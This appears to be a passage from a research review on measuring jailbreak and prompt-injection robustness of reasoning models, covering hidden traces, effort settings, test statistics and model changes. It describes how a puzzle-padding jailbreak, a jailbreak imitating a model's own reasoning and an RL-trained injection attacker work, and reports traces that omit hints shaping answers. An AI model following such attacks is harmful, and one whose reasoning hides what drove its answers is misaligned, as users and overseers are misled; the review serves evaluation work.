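The reasoning trace matters when the claim is about why a model resisted. A model may refuse because it reasoned about a rule, or because it has learned to refuse requests that look a certain way, whatever it writes beforehand. A filter outside the model may also produce the refusal. The user could see the same sentence, "I can't help with that", in all three cases. More generally, many questions about a model's behaviour can't be answered from the text that a closed service returns. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem.

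The cause affects which attacks will work next. Rewording the request can get an attacker past a model that refuses by reflex. It may not help against a model that works out what the user wants, but an attack that cuts the model's reasoning short might.

Two hypothetical models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and use an average of 400 reasoning tokens. In its traces, Model A identifies what the user is trying to do, compares it with a rule and concludes that it should refuse. Model B plans an answer in its traces, then refuses anyway because the request contains alarming words. Someone who saw only the refusal rates and token counts would think the models were equally good at applying rules. The table lists some observations that could distinguish them.

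| Observation | Model A | Model B | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the traces | They discuss the rule | They plan an answer | The provider, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Cut the traces short | Refuses fewer harmful requests | No change | The provider, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Send 50 harmless requests with alarming words | Refuses 4 | Refuses 40 | Any customer |
| Send 50 harmful requests in bland words | Refuses 42 | Refuses 12 | Any customer |

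The last two tests need few resources, so more robustness studies could include them. They show that model A's refusals depend on what a request means, while model B's depend on the words it uses. They do not show that A's written reasoning causes its refusals, because good training could also make a model respond to meaning automatically.

An outsider could go a little further by inventing a rule that no developer would have trained for, such as "never name a vegetable that grows underground", and then trying to make the model break it. A model that follows this rule when asked about many different soups is applying it to new cases rather than repeating a learned refusal, but it might do so without writing out any reasoning. The most direct test of whether the written reasoning matters is to cut the trace short, which researchers have done with open-weight models. For a closed model, the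 nearest substitute is a lower effort setting.

Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because it may produce the explanation without any access to the cause of its behaviour. Anthropic also warns that, on several recent Claude models, a request that tries to draw the internal reasoning into the answer may be refused under the category "reasoning_extraction". This could also distort an ordinary jailbreak test. If an attack prompt asks the model to show its thinking, the service may refuse for that reason, and a grader that ignores the category would count the refusal as resistance to the harmful request. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe false positives in this category as low in volume, but refusing an attack prompt that asks for hidden reasoning would be a true positive.

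### What token counts reveal

Token counts are the most useful thing providers disclose about hidden reasoning. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* states that the company's own count covers the raw reasoning, not the summary. Outsiders can therefore check how much more reasoning, if any, a higher setting produced.

Token counts for individual runs also reveal outliers. An average of 400 tokens over 100 runs might mean that every run used about 400, or that 90 runs used 100 and ten used 3,100. The second pattern could indicate the "nerd sniping" that Zaremba and colleagues found, and a cluster of very short runs could indicate an attack like their "Think Less".

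A count of zero rules out written reasoning on that request as the cause of a refusal. Anthropic tells developers that Claude decides on each request whether to think and that no effort level guarantees it will, so a count of zero can occur even in a high-effort test. If 30 of 90 refusals had a count of zero, the researcher would know that something other than written reasoning had caused those 30.

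Token counts are harder to compare between models. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did, so 400 tokens from the newer model contain less text. Models also differ in how much of their reasoning they write down. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". A short trace from such a model might provide as much protection as a longer one from its predecessor. OpenAI's pro mode bills all the model work behind an answer together, so the total may not correspond to the length of any single trace.

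Limits on output can also bias a test. Reasoning tokens count towards the maximum that a developer sets for a response. OpenAI warns that a model may reach this limit before it writes any visible answer, and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Suppose that, of 100 attacks on a model at high reasoning effort, 10 succeed and 20 are cut off before the model finishes reasoning. A grader that counts empty answers as failed attacks would report a success rate of 10%, when the rate among finished runs is 12.5%. Runs at high effort are more likely to hit the limit, so this error would make extra reasoning look more protective than it was.

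### What a summary may leave out

A summary gives some idea of what the reasoning was about. Anthropic says that a different model from the one the customer is using writes the summary and preserves the key ideas, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. In the soup example, the trace might contain 600 tokens about the recipe and one sentence about the planted line: "this instruction isn't from the user, so I'll ignore it". A fair summary for a cook would leave that sentence out, and a researcher reading the summary might then conclude that the model never noticed the attack.

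The summariser might also turn a muddled trace into a tidy argument, or make a passing mention of a rule sound like the reason for a decision. If a summary mentions a rule, the trace probably did too, but a rule's absence from the summary is only weak evidence that the trace left it out.

OpenAI's guide gives an example of a reasoning summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary is about 75 words long, mostly about how to keep the answer brief, and the answer is six words long. A customer cannot tell how much of the summary was in the reasoning trace and how much the summariser added.

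Providers can also change how they write summaries. *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service (AWS) for customers using Claude, warns that the prompt given to the summariser may change. A researcher who counted references to rules in January and again in June might therefore find a difference even if the model's reasoning had stayed the same. According to Anthropic's guide, the summaries for some older models start with a few lines that are more detailed, so they are not comparable with the newer ones.

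Summaries are sometimes missing, and the gaps may not be random. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from the company's staff described missing summaries for o3 and o3-pro as "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request includes tools. Prompt injection tests usually include tools, since the attack arrives in something the agent has fetched. Anthropic may also withhold parts of a model's reasoning for safety and return only an encrypted block. This seems likely to happen more often with harmful requests than with harmless ones.

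### Whether a full trace would settle the matter

Even a complete trace may not show what caused an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers or model families. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

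Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. The five hints that consisted of added text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged that the hint had contributed to the answer. A second method searched the traces for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
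|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 found no acknowledgement of the influence in the traces of about three in ten influenced answers. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

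The exact figures are uncertain. The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint, probably because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Young compared the methods with each other but did not check either against human labels. The panel was also given traces cut to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, which is shorter than the typical trace from most of the models. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the trace to acknowledge. Both the cut traces and the chance changes would make traces look less faithful than they were.

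Traces were still much more informative than answers, so a researcher who saw only the answers would have missed most of the evidence. In a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but there is a more ordinary explanation for at least some of it. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to explain their choice.

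The result gives reason to doubt that a rule cited in a trace caused the refusal, although it comes from multiple-choice hints, and a model may not be equally open about hints and jailbreaks. A stronger test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. Customers of the three providers can't edit the hidden reasoning in this way.

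Young's study also shows how hard it is to reproduce findings about traces. Young reported an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Updates are a possible explanation only because Young used a hosted service instead of running the open weights directly. Chen and colleagues also reported a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outsiders could at least have tried to repeat that test because the model returned its full reasoning to customers, but they can't do the same with Anthropic's current models. Researchers have recovered reasoning-like text from some closed models, but outsiders can't confirm that it is the models' actual reasoning because, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the real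 traces are unavailable for comparison.

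## Effort settings: outside tests of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.6-Terra

Customers who can't read or edit a closed model's reasoning can still raise its effort setting and see whether attacks fail more often. At least two outside teams have done this. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a jailbreak on GPT-5-mini, and *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections on GPT-5.6-Terra. Both models are newer than the ones in OpenAI's January 2025 experiments, so these tests replicate the experiments on different models rather than rerunning them. In both tests, attacks succeeded slightly less often at high effort than at low effort, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

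### What the setting controls

OpenAI says its effort setting "guides the model on how much to think". Anthropic's *Effort* calls the company's own setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes its levels as relative guidelines.

Developers produce effort levels in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects the published accounts. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt. Qwen3, another open-weight family, enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. Kimi K3's developers penalised the model during training for exceeding a token budget. The "high" settings of two models may therefore have little in common.

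The effort setting also affects what an agent does between reasoning steps. Anthropic tells developers that Claude tends to make fewer tool calls at lower effort. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol, a larger relative of Terra, increased its average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 as effort rose, on programming tasks it solved at every setting. But the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna averaged more calls with reasoning switched off (21.5) than at low effort (5.4).

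This affects prompt injection tests because an agent that opens more pages has more chances to read a planted instruction. Suppose the soup-recipe agent answers from a search preview in 30 of 100 low-effort runs and never opens the page. The attack succeeds in 20 of the other 70. At high effort, the agent opens the page in all 100 runs, and the attack again succeeds in 20. The overall success rate is 20% at both settings, but among runs where the agent read the planted instruction, the rate is 29% at low effort and 20% at high effort. Testers should therefore record whether the agent read the instruction in each run.

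Anthropic also says that Claude can skip thinking at any effort level on follow-up requests that only process tool results. Claude might therefore read a prompt injection in a tool result without writing any reasoning about it, even at maximum effort.

### From token budgets to named levels

Anthropic and Google used to let customers request a number of reasoning tokens. Google accepts a budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the model may use more or fewer. A researcher could test that model at nine budgets, each double the last. For Gemini 3 models, Google recommends named levels instead and warns that a numeric budget may give unexpected performance on Gemini 3 Pro. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Anthropic has deprecated its token budget on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and newer models such as Opus 4.7 return an error if a customer sets one.

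| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, up to Gemini 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Up to seven, from none to max, depending on the model | Five on current models, from low to max | Two to four, from minimal to high, depending on the model |
| Default | Differs by model; medium on GPT-5.6 | Medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, high on the others | Differs by model; medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash, high on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
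| Switching reasoning off | Not on GPT-6 Astra or the GPT-6.2 models | Not on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 | Not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash |
| Token budget | No | Only on older models | Designed for Gemini 2.5 |

A cap on response length is a poor substitute for a thinking budget. Google says its cap does not change how the model allocates its thinking.

The levels can also change meaning between versions. Anthropic says that a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5. It also lowered the default for its Opus models from high to medium with Opus 5.5, so a researcher who compared Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 without setting the effort level would change both the model and the level.

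Omitting the effort setting may not be equivalent to explicitly choosing the model's default level, although Anthropic's guide states that the two give exactly the same behaviour. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared them on Claude Sonnet 5, whose default is high, using 30 competition maths problems with five calls each. Calls that explicitly requested high effort cost about one cent more on average than calls that omitted the setting, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Moon had fixed the analysis before looking at the results. The difference could still be a fluke, or the service may not have matched the guide at the time, and a customer cannot tell which. A careful tester therefore sets the level explicitly and records the date.

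### GPT-5-mini and the puzzle attack

Zhao and colleagues attach a harmful request to a long, harmless logic puzzle so that the model spends most of its reasoning on the puzzle. An attacking model writes the prompts and revises them based on the target's answers. The harmful requests come from HarmBench, a public collection, and an automated judge grades the responses. On 100 requests, the attack succeeded 94% of the time against OpenAI's o4-mini and 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

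The researchers then tried 50 randomly chosen requests on GPT-5-mini at three effort settings. They did not test medium.

| Effort | Attack success rate | Successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 72% | 36 |
| Low | 76% | 38 |
| High | 68% | 34 |

The results at low and high effort differ by four requests. The 95% confidence interval for the change in attack success rate from low to high effort runs from a fall of about 26 percentage points to a rise of about 10. This range is consistent with high effort preventing a third of the successful attacks or making the model slightly easier to attack.

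Zhao and colleagues conclude that "increasing reasoning effort alone does not reliably improve robustness". This is sound advice for a developer, because an attack that works on 68% of requests at high effort is a serious problem whatever the rate at low effort. It is much weaker as evidence against OpenAI's claim that attacks succeed less often as reasoning increases, because a test this small would probably miss a moderate benefit.

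The result doesn't support the researchers' own theory either, which is that long, harmless reasoning weakens a model's tendency to refuse. In their pilot study, the open-weight model s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when they left its reasoning alone and 80% when they prompted it to reason for longer. If higher effort had the same effect on GPT-5-mini, attacks should have succeeded most often at high effort, but they succeeded least often there. However, attacks succeeded on only four more requests at low effort than at high, so the result gives little support to either theory.

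The puzzle may also have made the effort setting less important. If it led the model to generate thousands of tokens of reasoning even at low effort, the amount of reasoning might have been similar across the three settings. Zhao and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not specify how directly the setting controls the length of a reasoning trace. Token counts would show whether the amounts differed, but the published results for GPT-5-mini include only success rates. It is also unclear from the main text whether the attacking model revised its prompts separately for each setting.

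Another team would struggle to repeat this test exactly. Zhao and colleagues included only harmless demonstration prompts in their released code, and they told OpenAI and other developers about the attack before publishing it. A lower success rate in a later test could be due to weaker prompts or a fix by OpenAI.

### GPT-5.6-Terra and a trained attacker

Yin and colleagues used a much larger set of attacks. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write prompt injections. The attacker received a reward of 1 when the target carried out the planted task and 0 when it did not. Training directly against GPT-5.6-Terra did not work because every attack failed, so the attacker had no successes to learn from. The researchers solved this by training it first against GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, and then Terra.

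The researchers tested the attacker on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 cases in which an agent meets planted instructions while working on GitHub, shopping or everyday tasks. They had trained the attacker only on the GitHub cases, with the targets at medium effort. They then froze it and ran it against GPT-5.6-Terra at low, medium and high effort. It wrote ten injections for each case, for a total of 5,600 attempts at each setting.

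The first figure in each table cell is the share of all attempts that succeeded, which estimates an attacker's chance of succeeding on the first try. The figure after the slash is the share of cases in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

| Effort | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.6% / 62.8% | 18.3% / 44.5% | 9.4% / 38.3% | 19.4% / 48.4% |
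| Medium | 29.2% / 58.3% | 17.9% / 45.0% | 7.9% / 31.7% | 18.3% / 45.0% |
| High | 31.4% / 61.1% | 15.1% / 41.0% | 6.7% / 28.9% | 17.6% / 43.6% |

The researchers also tried the same attacker on AgentDojo, an older benchmark of 629 cases that they had not used in training. At medium effort, it succeeded in 10.4% of attempts and broke 29.9% of cases within ten attempts. Success per attempt fell most clearly on tasks in the messaging program Slack, from 63.1% at low effort to 57.1% at medium and 51.4% at high. Within ten attempts, the attacker still broke 95.2% of the Slack cases at low effort and 91.4% at both medium and high.

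Yin and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that overall attack success fell as effort rose on both benchmarks, though not in every group of tasks. On AgentDyn, however, the success rate fell from low to high effort by less than a tenth of its low-effort value, whereas OpenAI's human red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest of five compute levels as at the lowest. On the GitHub cases, the attacker's success rate per attempt was highest at high effort.

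The same attacker succeeded in 69.6% of attempts against Luna, 18.3% against Terra and 2.9% against GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers never trained it against Sol, so the 2.9% probably understates what a dedicated attacker could do. Even so, a developer worried about this attack would gain much more by switching from Terra to Sol than by raising Terra's effort setting.

### Success within ten attempts

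The attacker broke 48.4% of cases within ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 19.4% chance of success, it would have broken 88%. The cases evidently differ a great deal in difficulty, so repeated attempts on a hard case usually all fail.

The totals suggest that, if the difference is real, raising the effort protected a few more tasks and left the others about as exposed as before. At low effort, the attacker had about 1,086 successes across the 271 cases it broke at least once, averaging about four successes in ten attempts per case. At high effort, it had about 986 successes across 244 cases, which is again about four in ten. Almost all of the decline came from the attacker breaking fewer cases.

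### A frozen attacker is not an adaptive one

Yin and colleagues did not retrain the attacker for each setting, so their results show how one fixed attacker performed at three levels of effort, not how well an attacker could do after adapting to high or low effort. When they trained the same attacker further against another model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate per attempt rose from 14.2% to 61.9%. Even a small fraction of that gain would exceed the 1.8-point gap between low and high effort on Terra.

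Retraining might also widen the gap, if an attacker could learn more from a low-effort target. The existing figures show no sign that training at medium effort fitted the attacker to that setting specifically, since its success rate on the GitHub cases it trained on was lowest at medium. But training a separate attacker for each setting would be a much better test.

Cost is the main obstacle. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, and training against Terra at three effort settings would require paying for the most expensive stage three times. They note that OpenAI has its own trained attacker, GPT-Red, but has not released the model or its training details.

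### How many attempts a test needs

A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates at the two settings. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes all attempts are independent. For GPT-5-mini, with rates of 76% and 68%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1824 + 0.2176) / 0.08² = 490.

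| Difference to detect | Needed at each setting | Used at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, 76% against 68% | 490 requests | 50 requests |
| GPT-5.6-Terra per attempt, 19.4% against 17.6% | About 7,300 attempts | 5,600 attempts, ten per case |
| GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts, 48.4% against 43.6% | About 1,690 cases | 560 cases |

The formula squares the difference, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many attempts. With 50 requests per setting, Zhao and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 76% only if the rate at high effort was about 50% or lower. About 200 independent attempts per setting would give the same chance of detecting a halving of Terra's 19.4% rate.

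Repeated attempts on the same case add less information than attempts on new cases. If any two attempts on a case have a correlation of ρ, and there are *m* attempts per case, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

A correlation of about 0.45 roughly fits the published totals for Terra. With ten attempts per case, the factor is about 5, so the 7,300 attempts become about 37,000, spread over 3,700 cases. By the same factor, the 5,600 attempts at each setting carried only as much information as about 1,100 independent ones. The 95% interval for the change from low to high effort therefore runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1.5. This is too wide to show whether higher effort helped at all, but it is very unlikely that higher effort halved this attacker's success rate.

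Pairing can reduce the number needed. Instead of comparing totals, the researcher runs the same requests at both settings and looks at the ones whose outcome changed. If *b* is the share of requests where the attack worked only at low effort, and *c* the share where it worked only at high effort, the number of requests needed is

n = 7.84 × [(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

Pairing helps most when a request that works at one setting nearly always works at the other. If an 8-point difference came from 10% of requests changing in one direction and 2% in the other, about 140 requests would be enough instead of 490. If 24% changed one way and 16% the other, the researcher would still need about 480.

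The GPT-5-mini result would not be statistically significant even in the best case for an effect. In that case, the attack worked on four requests at low effort but not at high effort, and no requests showed the reverse. An exact test would give a p-value of 0.125, above the 0.05 threshold.

A paired test, which compares each case's outcomes at low and high effort, might settle the Terra result, at least for the frozen attacker. The attacker broke 27 more of the 560 cases at low effort than at high effort, and the test would find this difference significant if fewer than about 190 cases changed outcome. That is quite plausible, because attempts on the same case tended to succeed or fail together. Yin and colleagues could run the test from their logs without any more attacks, and outsiders could too if the team published the result for each case.

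A model can give different answers to the same prompt at the same effort setting, so a changed outcome on one case is weak evidence that effort made a difference. In the capability tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol failed eight tasks at xhigh effort that it had solved at high, and solved five that it had failed. When the team analysed four runs of each task on another benchmark, it found that such losses were about as frequent as expected by chance. Robustness tests also need several runs per case at each setting, analysed with the case as the unit.

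### Plotting success against tokens

The names of the effort settings show the order of the results but not how far apart they are. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measures how many output tokens two OpenAI models used per move in tic-tac-toe.

| Effort | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 351 | 1,055 |
| Medium | 763 | 3,527 |
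| High | 1,899 | 7,248 |

GPT-5 nano used more tokens at low effort than GPT-5 mini did at medium, so a chart that lined up the two models by setting would compare very different amounts of reasoning. Going from low to medium multiplied nano's tokens by 3.3 and mini's by 2.2. Because the steps are uneven, a chart that spaced low, medium and high equally would distort the shape of both curves.

Testers should therefore group runs by effort setting and plot the attack success rate at each setting against the setting's average number of reasoning tokens.

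Testers also need separate token counts for each attack, because an attack's wording can change how much the model thinks. Anthropic tells developers that asking Claude to think hard encourages reasoning on that turn and asking it to answer directly suppresses it, and an attacker can include the same requests. If one attack shortens the reasoning at every setting while another lengthens it, an average over both could hide the effect of effort on each.

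Neither Yin and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues published token counts for each effort setting, so nobody can put their results on a common scale with each other or with OpenAI's charts, which have no units. Yin and colleagues tested no setting above high, although Sun and colleagues ran the same model at xhigh.

Three effort settings are too few to establish a trend. Terra's success rate per attempt fell by 1.1 points from low to medium and by 0.7 from medium to high. If each further step up in effort brought a fall about two-thirds the size of the last, the rate would level off at around 16%. If each further step instead brought a fall of 0.9 points, the average of the two observed falls, the rate would reach zero after about 20 more steps. Within their margins of error, the three figures fit both patterns, and they also fit no change at all.

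Even the more hopeful pattern might not help in practice. Suppose high effort uses five times as many tokens as low effort (roughly the ratio for GPT-5 mini at tic-tac-toe), and each further fivefold increase lowers Terra's success rate by another 1.8 points. Reaching zero would take almost ten more fivefold increases, or about seven million times as many tokens as high effort uses.

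## Models that change or disappear: o1 and its successors

A comparison between low and high reasoning effort is fair only if the model stays the same throughout. OpenAI's o1 may have changed within two months. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues reported in *H-CoT* (2025) that o1 at first refused about 98% of their disguised harmful requests, and that later updates made it noticeably less safe.

Their test set has 50 requests for criminal methods on ten subjects, including drugs, terrorism and self-harm. Each is written as if by someone who trains police officers, other professionals or students. In January 2025, the researchers sent each request to o1 ten times through the ChatGPT website, using five Pro accounts in the United States. They counted an attempt as a failure if o1 refused or only gave advice on preventing the crime. Four of the 500 attempts (0.8%) succeeded.

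The researchers also tried a jailbreak that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model starts on the task without considering whether to refuse. It succeeded in 94.6% of attempts in January, so an update could not have raised the rate much. The claim about updates therefore applies mainly to the plain requests.

Kuo and colleagues tested o1 again in February and found it significantly less safe in several categories. They also connected through proxy servers, which make a user appear to be somewhere else, and found that the apparent location had a substantial effect. They present both results in charts, but do not state in the accompanying text how large the differences were or how many attempts they made in February. The caption also confusingly describes the rates as success under the jailbreak. They suggest that OpenAI may have traded safety for performance and cost to compete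 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but their only evidence is the timing.

### What could have lowered the refusal rate

Sampling noise could explain a small change in the success rate but not a large one. If all attempts were independent, 13 successes (2.6%) in a second batch of 500 would differ significantly from the four in the first. If repeated attempts at one request were as closely correlated as in the GPT-5.6-Terra test, the February success rate would have to reach roughly 8% for the difference to be significant. Results for single categories are much less reliable because the published percentages imply that each category has only two to seven requests.

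How the researchers chose requests could also have lowered the refusal rate. They selected requests partly because o1 refused them, so the set favours the January model. Suppose the January model refuses 80 of 100 borderline requests and the researchers keep those 80. The February model also refuses 80 of the original 100, but only 70 of them are in the set. The refusal rate on the set drops from 100% to 88%, although the February model is as strict as the January one.

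The effect of location, if real, suggests that something outside the model's weights was involved, because a single set of weights should respond to a request the same way wherever the user is. A filter, a hidden instruction or a different version of the model for some users could explain the difference, and any of these could also have changed between January and February. Kuo and colleagues also noticed subtle differences in safety checks between ChatGPT's Pro and Plus accounts.

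An update to o1 itself remains a plausible explanation, but the website results cannot distinguish it from other causes. Running the same requests on o1's dated snapshot in both months would have helped narrow these down. If the snapshot's refusal rate had held steady while the website's fell, the cause would have been something OpenAI changed on the website. If both had fallen, the researchers would have had reason to doubt either the snapshot or their own grading. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1, so nobody outside the company can run this check through the public service.

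### Snapshots, aliases and serving systems

Developers who use OpenAI's API can request a model by a dated name, such as o1-2024-12-17, or by an alias, such as o1. The dated name refers to a snapshot, while the alias refers to whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to it. With either name, the model's output also depends on the system that serves the weights.

| | What can change | What OpenAI promises |
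|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | In principle, nothing that affects the output | No such changes, and notice before withdrawal |
| Alias | The provider can point it to a new version | Notice before withdrawal, but not a fixed model |
| Serving system | Hardware, software, hidden instructions, filters | The notice periods for withdrawals do not cover these changes |

Angermeir and colleagues quoted the promise about snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists withdrawals, slightly complicates that promise. In August 2026 it defined "legacy" models as those that no longer receive updates, which implies that other models do. The definition does not specify whether those updates apply to snapshots or only to aliases.

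A model can change substantially while its API name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Serving systems can alter results even when the weights stay fixed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

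Some reports of silent changes actually compare openly different versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 without any version change. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the original study explicitly compared different versions. The fall is good evidence that a successor can behave differently, but not that a snapshot changed.

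### Withdrawal dates

A snapshot that never changes is still no use for a rerun after the provider withdraws it. OpenAI's documentation gives these dates:

| Model | Notice given | Withdrawal | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 28 April 2025 | 28 July 2025 | o3 |
| o1-mini | 28 April 2025 | 27 October 2025 | o4-mini |
| o1, o3-mini | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
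| o4-mini | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
| o3, first GPT-5 snapshot | 11 June 2026 | Scheduled for 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
| First GPT-5-mini snapshot | 11 June 2026 | Scheduled for 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1-Terra |

Counting from the end of January 2025, outsiders had 178 days to rerun OpenAI's original experiments on o1-preview and 269 days to rerun those on o1-mini. They could have attempted only the tests whose materials they had or could rebuild. The roughly six months for o1-preview is very little time for a research team to read a paper, obtain funding, build the tests and run them. By the time *Get RICH or Die Scaling* criticized the original findings at a 2026 conference, neither model was available.

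Later models have lasted longer. Judging by the dates in their names, the o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 snapshots will each have been available for 16 to 22 months. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, researchers will also be unable to rerun Zhao and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini through the public API from 11 December 2026.

Switching to the recommended replacement means replicating the experiment on a different model instead of rerunning it. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than the versions they succeeded, so a different attack success rate on a replacement might have nothing to do with reasoning. OpenAI is also withdrawing o3 and o4-mini, the replacements it recommended for the two models from January 2025. It has already withdrawn o4-mini, and o3 is due to follow on 11 December.

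OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but says it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It also says developers can sometimes pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and tells them to contact its sales team. This could in principle let researchers rerun an experiment after the shutdown. However, OpenAI lists no price and doesn't guarantee that a particular model will be available, and the option seems better suited to a company maintaining a product than to a university team that needs a few thousand answers.

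### Detecting a changed model from one token

Outsiders can check whether a model has changed while it is available. The most sensitive of the inexpensive methods uses log probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text, which gives much more information than the chosen token alone.

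These numbers vary slightly even when the model is the same, because the service may process a request alongside different traffic or on different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" several times, asking for one token of output each time, and save the log probabilities.
2. Repeat this later with the same number of requests.
3. Average the log probability of each token in each batch. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
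4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences.
5. Shuffle all the responses into two random batches and recalculate. Repeat many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

With *n* different tokens, the result of the fourth step is

S = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*. Suppose there are only two tokens. Their averages were −0.50 and −1.20 in January and are −0.62 and −1.10 in February. The differences are 0.12 and 0.10, so S is 0.11. If only three of 1,000 random shuffles give 0.11 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the researcher concludes that something has changed.

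A meaningless prompt works because most changes to a model, such as fine-tuning (further training), alter nearly all of its weights at least slightly. In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Its overall score for separating changed models from unchanged ones was 0.915, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two methods that compare the text of answers scored 0.878 and 0.670. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

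Hourly monitoring for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two methods. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (models as offered by particular providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

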